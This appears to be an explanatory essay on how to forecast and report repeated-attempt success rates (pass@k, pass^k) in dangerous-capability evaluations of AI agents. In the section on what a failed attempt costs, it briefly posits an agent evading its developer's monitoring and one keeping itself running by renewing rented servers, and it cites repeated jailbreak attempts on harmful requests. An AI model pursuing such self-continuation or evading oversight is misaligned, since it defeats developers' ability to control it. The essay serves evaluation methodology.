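When pass@k is high, the fitted curve implies that the average failure rate falls only as a power of k. This looks puzzling at first, because on a single task the chance that every attempt fails falls exponentially, which is much faster. If each attempt has a 50% chance of success, the chance that all of them fail is about 0.1% after ten attempts and about 1 in 10^30 after a hundred.

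Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025), in *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?*, showed that the hardest tasks cause this power-law decline in the failure rate. The agent soon solves the easy tasks, so the remaining failures increasingly come from tasks with tiny success rates. If success rates are spread evenly between 0 and 100%, the average failure rate after k attempts is 1/(k + 1), so ten times as many attempts cut it to about a tenth. More generally, if the density of tasks with success rate p is proportional to p^(b − 1) near p = 0, the average failure rate is roughly proportional to k^(−b) for large k. If b = 0.3, ten times as many attempts only halve the failure rate.

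Schaeffer and colleagues checked this explanation on attempts to get models to comply with 159 harmful requests. As attempts increased, the failure rate fell roughly as a power law for most models, but faster for Llama 3 8B. Every request succeeded on that model within the available attempts, so there was no group of very hard requests to slow the decline.

Their forecasting method fits a curve to the spread of success rates and calculates pass@k from that curve. In tests on synthetic data, it estimated the exponent b with about a tenth of the error of the usual method, which fits a straight line to pass@k on logarithmic scales. On real data, the two methods mostly agreed, but both used all the available samples, so the comparison didn't test whether either could predict results outside those samples.

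Kazdan, Sullivan and colleagues (2025), in *Efficient Prediction of pass@k Scaling in Large Language Models*, did run such a test. Like Tironi and colleagues, they fit a Beta distribution to the observed counts of successes. They predict the unsolved share after k attempts as

β/(α + β) × (β + 1)/(α + β + 1) × … × (β + k − 1)/(α + β + k − 1)

where α and β are the two parameters of the distribution. Each factor is the predicted chance that a task will resist one more attempt after resisting all the earlier ones. The factors get closer to 1 because tasks that survive many attempts tend to be hard.

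Kazdan and colleagues also make more attempts on hard problems. They always make the next attempt on a problem with the fewest successes so far, and break ties by choosing one with the fewest attempts. This makes sense because a forecast of pass@1,000 hardly changes if a problem's success rate is 75% rather than 25%, but changes a lot if it is 1% rather than 0.01%.

The researchers tested the method on programming problems, mathematics problems and harmful requests, with three to six models for each. In the main comparison, each forecasting method used 10,000 samples in total, or roughly 50 to 100 per problem, to predict pass@k for k up to 1,000. They compared the predictions with results from 10,000 samples per problem. The new method came closest across the models and datasets, and for some models its mean squared error was less than a tenth of the alternatives'. The straight-line method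 often predicted pass rates above 100%, and the earlier method based on Schaeffer and colleagues' work underestimated pass@k for large k.

Some of the method's best results come from easier tests. With only 256 attempts spread over 64 simulated problems, it predicted pass@1,000 with a typical error of about 0.2 percentage points. The simulated success rates were spread evenly from 0 to 100%, which is a Beta distribution, so they fit the method's assumption exactly.

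A harder simulation had 50 problems with a 30% success rate and 50 impossible ones. The forecasts were too high when every problem got the same number of attempts, because the fitted curve treated impossible problems as hard ones. Concentrating attempts on the unsolved problems corrected the error much faster. On the real datasets, the researchers had difficulty separating the benefit of this sampling strategy from that of the better fit.

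Singh and Singh's check of the Beta assumption gave mixed results. For this check, they fitted a Beta distribution to the exact counts that 64 attempts per task would produce, without the extra sampling of hard problems. They assigned a very small positive success rate, instead of zero, to tasks with no successes in 10,000 attempts.

| Problems and Llama-3 model | Pass@1,000 estimated from 10,000 attempts | Forecast from 64 attempts |
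|---|---|---|
| MATH, 8B | 93.4% | 91.3% |
| MATH, 70B | 97.0% | 95.7% |
| GSM8K, 70B | 99.8% | 99.999% |
| CodeContests, 70B | 31.9% | 27.7% |

The forecasts were all off by no more than about 4 percentage points, which is good enough for many purposes. On GSM8K, however, the forecast failure rate was about 200 times too low, because the Beta curve cannot fit a single very hard problem among many easy ones. In the other three cases, the forecast for pass@1,000 was too low, which is the more worrying error for a dangerous capability.

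The CodeContests comparison also depends on the success rates assumed for the 87 of 140 problems that the model never solved. Setting these rates to zero gives a pass@1,000 of 28.7%, close to the forecast. Assuming a small positive rate for each of these problems, which even 10,000 failures can't rule out, gives the 31.9% in the table.

A Beta distribution can't represent a group of impossible tasks, so its pass@k forecast always approaches 100% as k grows. The invented agent can never exceed 90%, because six of its 60 variants are impossible. A Beta distribution that matches the agent's average success rate and pass@10 predicts a pass@100 of about 75%, compared with the true 79%.

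Faulty tasks create the same kind of ceiling. Brown and colleagues found that Llama-3-70B-Instruct never reached 100% on their GSM8K problems because one reference answer was wrong.

The method also assumes that attempts are independent and have a fixed success rate. Kazdan and colleagues explicitly exclude attempts that learn from earlier failures, which is how a persistent attacker would probably work. Their real data consist of short answers to more than a hundred problems per benchmark. A dangerous-capability suite with 20 task families and ten long attempts at each task would provide much less data for the fit, and none of these forecasting studies tested such a suite.

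## How to report repeated attempts in a dangerous-capability evaluation

Nobody has shown that ten attempts at each task in a small suite can predict the results of a hundred. Some researchers also doubt that evaluators should report pass@k for agents at all. Wattamwar, Anandani and Kakirwar (2026), in *The Evaluation Context Protocol (ECP)*, call pass@k "dangerously misleading" for agents that a company plans to deploy, because such agents must succeed on the first attempt without supervision. They prefer pass^k, citing an agent with a pass@3 of 97% and a pass^3 of about 34%. They present this as a test result, but the formulas give the same figures for a single task with a 70% success rate. On a suite of unequal tasks with the same average, the gap would be narrower. El Filali and Bedar (2026), in *Towards More Standardized AI Evaluation*, go further and write that a single correct output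 "proves nothing".

The counterargument is that one success can be enough for harm. In *STREAM (ChemBio)*, a standard for reporting tests of chemical and biological capabilities, McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues (2025) argue that a model's maximum score may deserve extra weight because a single dangerous answer could have serious consequences. A rare high score, they add, may also be an early sign of what the model could do with better tools. El Filali and Bedar themselves quote a definition of evaluation as early warning of a dangerous capability, and one correct output can matter a lot for that purpose.

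Princeton University's *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (2026) compares two models with the same accuracy, one that always fails on the same tasks and one that fails on different tasks each time. A company would prefer the first, because it can identify the tasks the model fails and work around them. Someone who wants to misuse a model and can retry in private would prefer the second, because with enough attempts it can complete every task.

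### What a failed attempt costs

Suppose an attempt succeeds with probability p, and a defender notices each failure with probability d and then prevents any further attempts. The agent gets to make another attempt only if the last one failed unnoticed, which has probability r = (1 − p)(1 − d). The chance of a success within k attempts is therefore

p × (1 + r + r² + … + r^(k−1)) = p × (1 − r^k)/(1 − r)

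This probability equals ordinary pass@k if the defender never notices a failure, and p (pass@1) if the defender always does. The table shows the values in between for an agent with a 10% success rate.

| Chance that a defender notices a failure | Success within 10 attempts | Success within 100 attempts |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 65% | above 99.9% |
| 5% | 55% | 69% |
| 20% | 34% | 36% |
| 50% | 18% | 18% |
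| 100% | 10% | 10% |

Whether an attacker can make ten attempts or a hundred matters a great deal if there is no detection, but very little if each attempt has a 20% chance of being detected.

Pass@k suits a threat in which failed attempts carry no penalty and success is easy to recognize. For example, someone looking for a flaw in a program on their own computer can fail without being noticed and confirm a real find with a quick test. Here k should be the number of attempts they can afford. If they have $5,000 and each attempt costs $50, k should be 100, and reporting pass@10 would understate the danger from an agent that rarely succeeds.

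Pass@1 is the appropriate score for an agent trying to evade its own developer's monitoring, if the developer would shut the agent down after the first failure. Pass@10 would overstate the danger in that case. But an attacker with many targets may lose only one of them with each failure. With 1,000 similar targets and a 1% chance of success against each, the attacker would succeed against ten on average, so the evaluator should report pass@1 together with the number of targets.

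Pass^k suits plans that require the same task to succeed every time. Suppose an agent trying to keep itself running has to renew its rented server every day for 30 days, and one missed renewal ends the plan. It would have a 74% chance of lasting all 30 days if its daily success rate were 99%, but only a 4% chance if the rate were 90%. Its pass@10 on a single renewal would be close to 100% in both cases.

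These examples assume that the attacker can recognize a success. An attacker who can't, and picks one of ten results at random, has only a pass@1 chance of picking a correct one. Someone with the materials to test two laboratory procedures has a pass@2 chance at best, however many versions the model writes. So k can't exceed the number of results the attacker can check.

The critics are therefore right about products and about threats in which the first failure ends the attempt, but their argument doesn't apply to work that someone can repeat and check in private. Because evaluators often won't know which kind of threat they face, they have good reason to publish enough data for readers to calculate all three measures.

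### What the report should contain

- Successes and attempts for every task. With these, a reader can calculate pass@1, pass@k and pass^k for any k up to the number of attempts, and can see which tasks are close to a cut-off. If the task names are sensitive, codes will do.
- The value of k and how the evaluators chose it. As the worked table showed, one extra attempt can more than double a headline count, so an evaluator who picks k after seeing the results can almost pick the headline.
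- The budget for each attempt in tokens, time and money, and how many attempts ran out. An attempt that hits its limit while still making progress is weaker evidence of inability than one that gives up early.
- What the evaluators reset between attempts, including files, accounts, running programs and the agent's own notes. Anything left over may make the attempts depend on each other.
- The variants in each family, what distinguishes them and how much weight each gets. Giving the average with equal weight per task and again with equal weight per family shows whether one large family drives the result.
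- How long people take on each task, who they were, and whether the evaluators measured the times or estimated them. "Hard" otherwise means only that the designers expected a task to be hard.
- Every excluded or repeated run, and the rule for excluding it. Sediqin and colleagues identify infrastructure failures from signs such as exhausted credit, a dead test machine or a run with no tool calls. It also helps to give the score with the excluded runs counted as failures.
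- How many successes someone audited and how many they overturned. On Terminal-Bench, only 42.2% of 180 recorded passes cleared all four of the checks that Sediqin and colleagues use, mainly because results changed between runs. Unstable results don't disqualify a success under pass@k, but evaluators should audit every success on a task that has only one or two.
- The elicitation, including prompts, tools, extra training, active safeguards and the time spent on all this. The report also has to define an attempt. If the evaluators let a scorer pick the best of five answers within each attempt, ten attempts are really fifty.
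- The thresholds, written down before testing. The report should say whether a threshold applies to the estimate or to one end of its interval. After ten failures, the estimated pass@10 meets a rule requiring "below 50%", but the upper bound doesn't.

### Eight attempts at 480 office tasks

*APEX-Agents* (Vidgen, Mann and colleagues, 2026) reports results on ordinary office work in a way that evaluators of dangerous capabilities could largely copy. Investment banking analysts, management consultants and corporate lawyers wrote 480 tasks set in 33 "worlds", which are simulated projects with their own emails, spreadsheets and other files. Each of eight agents attempted every task eight times, for a total of 30,720 attempts. The table shows results for five of the agents, with approximate 95% margins of error in percentage points.

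| Agent | Pass@1 | Pass@8 | Pass^8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 24.0% ± 3.3 | 36.7% ± 4.4 | 13.4% |
| GPT-5.2 | 23.0% ± 3.2 | 40.0% ± 4.4 | 11.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 18.4% ± 2.9 | 34.0% ± 4.3 | 8.8% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 18.4% ± 2.7 | 37.3% ± 4.4 | 6.5% |
| Kimi K2 Thinking | 4.0% ± 1.2 | 14.4% ± 3.0 | 0.3% |

Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro have the same pass@1, but Gemini 3 Pro solved more tasks at least once and fewer tasks every time. On these estimates, Gemini 3 Pro is the better choice for someone who can retry, and Opus 4.5 for someone who needs a dependable agent. Publishing only one of the three columns would have hidden this difference.

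Vidgen and colleagues describe pass@8 as an "indicative ceiling" on what the agents can do, and the eighth attempt added no more than one percentage point for any agent. But if an agent gained a full point from its eighth attempt and later gains shrank in proportion to 1/k, attempts nine to 100 would add about 20 points.

The margins of error come from resampling the 480 tasks as if they were independent. But about 15 tasks share each world, with the same files and the same fictional or real company. If results within a world had a correlation of only 0.1, the standard error would be about 1.5 times as large by Kish's design effect formula, and the interval for Gemini 3 Flash would run from about 19% to 29%. Resampling whole worlds would account for this correlation.

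The paper also reports several items on the list above. It counts any attempt that exceeds 250 steps as a failure and gives each agent's token use, which matters because Gemini 3 Flash used nearly five times as many tokens as GPT-5.2 under the same step limit. A language-model judge marks each task requirement separately. When checked against human labels, the judge had wrongly accepted 1.3% of unmet requirements, an error that matters more for pass@8 than for pass@1.

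Experts who hadn't worked on the tasks also did 96 of them from scratch. They found minor problems in 10% and took 1.37 hours on average. The average estimate for those 96 tasks was 1.70 hours, which is 24% too high. Vidgen and colleagues report an overestimate of 33% because they used the average estimate for the whole benchmark.

### How uncertain an average over tasks is

Milletarì and Kundu give a formula for the uncertainty of an average success rate:

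variance of the average = (variance between tasks + mean sampling variance within tasks) / number of tasks

The variance between tasks measures how much their true success rates differ. The sampling variance within a task with success rate p and N attempts is p(1 − p)/N. Both contribute to the variance of the average success rate across tasks. More attempts per task reduce only the sampling contribution, while more tasks reduce both.

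If the tasks' success rates, p, are spread evenly from 0 to 100%, the variance between tasks is 1/12 and the average of p(1 − p) is 1/6. With 20 tasks and ten attempts at each, the variance of the average success rate is (0.083 + 0.017)/20 = 0.005. The standard error is its square root, 7.1 percentage points. The table gives the standard error for other plans.

| Tasks | Attempts at each task | Total attempts | Standard error (percentage points) |
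|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 1 | 20 | 11.2 |
| 20 | 10 | 200 | 7.1 |
| 20 | 100 | 2,000 | 6.5 |
| 40 | 5 | 200 | 5.4 |
| 200 | 1 | 200 | 3.5 |

Increasing the number of attempts from 200 to 2,000 on the same 20 tasks reduces the standard error by about half a percentage point. Spreading the original 200 attempts over 200 tasks, one per task, halves the standard error. But pass@10 needs at least ten attempts per task, so reporting it limits how many tasks a given budget can cover.

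The same formula works for an average pass@10, using each task's pass@10 instead of its success rate. Across 20 tasks with evenly spread success rates, the standard error of the average pass@10 is 6.4 percentage points with ten attempts per task and 4.4 with unlimited attempts.

Whether to include the variance between tasks depends on the claim. NIST's *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models*, which introduces a February 2026 report, distinguishes "benchmark accuracy", performance on exactly these test items, from "generalized accuracy", performance on the wider set of similar items. For benchmark accuracy, only the randomness of the attempts matters. Claims about a dangerous capability are nearly always about generalized accuracy, where the variance between tasks matters too. In the invented evaluation with ten attempts per variant, the average pass@10 has a standard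 error of 3.5 points for those 20 families and 8.2 points for families like them.

The NIST report also recommends considering a statistical model that estimates the difficulty of each item. Such a model needs more assumptions but usually gives narrower intervals, and it separates variation between items from variation between attempts at the same item. In one example, a group of language models averaged about 83% on each of two question sets, one about data tables and the other about logical fallacies. Their answers to each question were less consistent in the logic set, so retries would probably help more there.

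Milletarì and Kundu's formula assumes that tasks are independent draws from one population, and they warn that related or deliberately selected tasks may need a different model. With 60 unrelated variants, ten attempts at each and evenly spread success rates, the standard error is 4.1 points. It rises to 5.5 points if the variants come in families of three with a correlation of 0.5 between their true success rates, and to 6.7 points if all three variants in each family have the same success rate. The simplest remedy is to apply the formula to the 20 family averages.

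*Don't Pass@k* (Hariri, Samandar and colleagues, 2025) proposes replacing pass@k with a Bayesian estimate of the success rate. The evaluator starts with a prior, which describes how plausible each success rate is before the test, and updates it with the observed counts. This gives an average and a credible interval, a range that contains the true rate with a stated probability if the prior is right. The method also handles partial credit. In tests of eleven models on four sets of competition mathematics problems, Hariri and colleagues found that pass@k gave unstable rankings when there were few attempts and needed more attempts than their method to reach the true ranking.

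Bayesian estimation is a good way to estimate success rates, but a ranking by success rate can't replace pass@k where retries are free, as the results for Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro suggest. The Bayesian estimate can be converted into a pass@10, but after a run of failures the result depends heavily on the prior. If the prior treats every success rate as equally plausible, the expected pass@10 after ten failures is 48%. With a prior that gives even odds of a success rate below 0.1% (a Beta distribution with parameters 0.1 and 1), it is 6%. An evaluator who uses this method should publish the prior and show how the result changes under another one.

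Hariri and colleagues also advise evaluators not to declare a winner when two intervals overlap. This discourages people from making too much of small differences, but it is a strict test. When two independent estimates are equally precise, their 95% intervals stop overlapping only once the p-value from an ordinary significance test falls to about 0.006. In *APEX-Agents*, the pass@1 intervals of GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5 overlap, yet a task-by-task test found a significant difference between the two agents. An evaluator who followed the overlap rule could dismiss a real increase in a dangerous capability.

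### What existing guidance asks for

The reporting standard by McCaslin and colleagues comes closest to the list above. Version 1, from August 2025, covers only chemical and biological benchmarks, although they expect it to be fairly easy to extend to areas such as cybersecurity. A report meets the minimum if it gives suitable summary statistics, usually the mean and the maximum, with a measure of uncertainty. For full credit, it must also give the number of runs.

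The minimum should include the number of runs. A maximum over 100 runs tends to be higher than one over five, so a maximum reported without the number of runs has the same problem as a pass@k score with an unknown k. The checklist also has no item for successes and attempts on each task. It does cover which results would rule a capability in or out, and whether the developer registered in advance what would prove its conclusions wrong.

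In *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, NIST invited comments until March 31, 2026, on the draft NIST AI 800-2, which covers language models and agents. According to the Princeton researchers, the draft treats the number of trials per test item mainly as a trade-off between cost and uncertainty. It names the same two sources of variation as Milletarì and Kundu's formula and suggests that evaluators consider publishing results for each item. The Princeton researchers want repeated runs to be a basic requirement and also ask for the variance on each task. They use five runs per task.

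The draft was still the version in use in July 2026, when the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, whose ten members include the United States, the United Kingdom and the European Union, built on it in *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026). The network advises evaluators to weigh statistical power against cost when choosing the numbers of items and trials, and to record each change they make during elicitation. The document does not cover agent evaluations or the interpretation of results, although many of its practices also apply to agents.

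El Filali and Bedar point out that Article 55 of the EU's AI Act requires evaluations of general-purpose models to use standardized, state-of-the-art protocols, but gives little guidance on what these are. According to the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, an appendix to the safety and security chapter of the accompanying Code of Practice requires evaluations to demonstrate internal validity, external validity and reproducibility. These requirements don't set a number of attempts, but they support several items on the list. Audits and resets support internal validity because they help show that a score reflects the agent and not a fault in the test. External validity means that results carry over to real conditions, so the choice of k has to match the threat. Reproducing a pass@10 score requires knowing the budget and the number of attempts.

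### The headline rewritten

Suppose the evaluator of the invented agent makes 20 attempts at each of the 60 variants, and the counts come out as close to their expected values as whole numbers allow. The headline is then "pass@10 exceeds 50% on 14 of 20 task families". A full version could read as follows, with the details of the procedure also invented:

> The evaluators tested the agent on 20 task families, each with an easy, a medium and a hard variant, which take skilled people about 30 minutes, two hours and eight hours respectively. They timed people on 45 variants and estimated the other 15. The agent made 20 attempts at every variant, each with up to 5 million tokens and a freshly restored machine with no notes from earlier attempts. It succeeded in 242 of 400 attempts at easy variants, 89 of 400 at medium and 38 of 400 at hard. Its average success rate was 31% (95% interval for similar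 families, 20% to 42%), and its average pass@10 was 61% (46% to 76%). The evaluators chose k = 10 before testing because the attacker in their threat scenario could make at most 10 attempts. Averaged equally over the three variants, pass@10 exceeded 50% in 14 families, but six of these would have missed the cut-off if one successful attempt at the medium variant had failed. On the hard variants alone, pass@10 exceeded 50% in 6 families. The agent solved the hard variant once in two other families and never in the remaining 12. The developer had committed in advance to act if the hard-variant count reached 10. The estimate of 6 doesn't rule out a true count of 10, because an agent with a pass@10 of 50% on a task fails all 20 attempts a quarter of the time. The evaluators reran 17 attempts in which the test machine crashed before the agent's first action. Two reviewers read every success on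 a hard variant and on any variant with fewer than three successes, and overturned four, which count as failures here. The evaluators spent three weeks improving the prompts and tools on separate practice tasks, and tested a version of the model trained not to refuse. An appendix lists the successes and attempts for all 60 variants.
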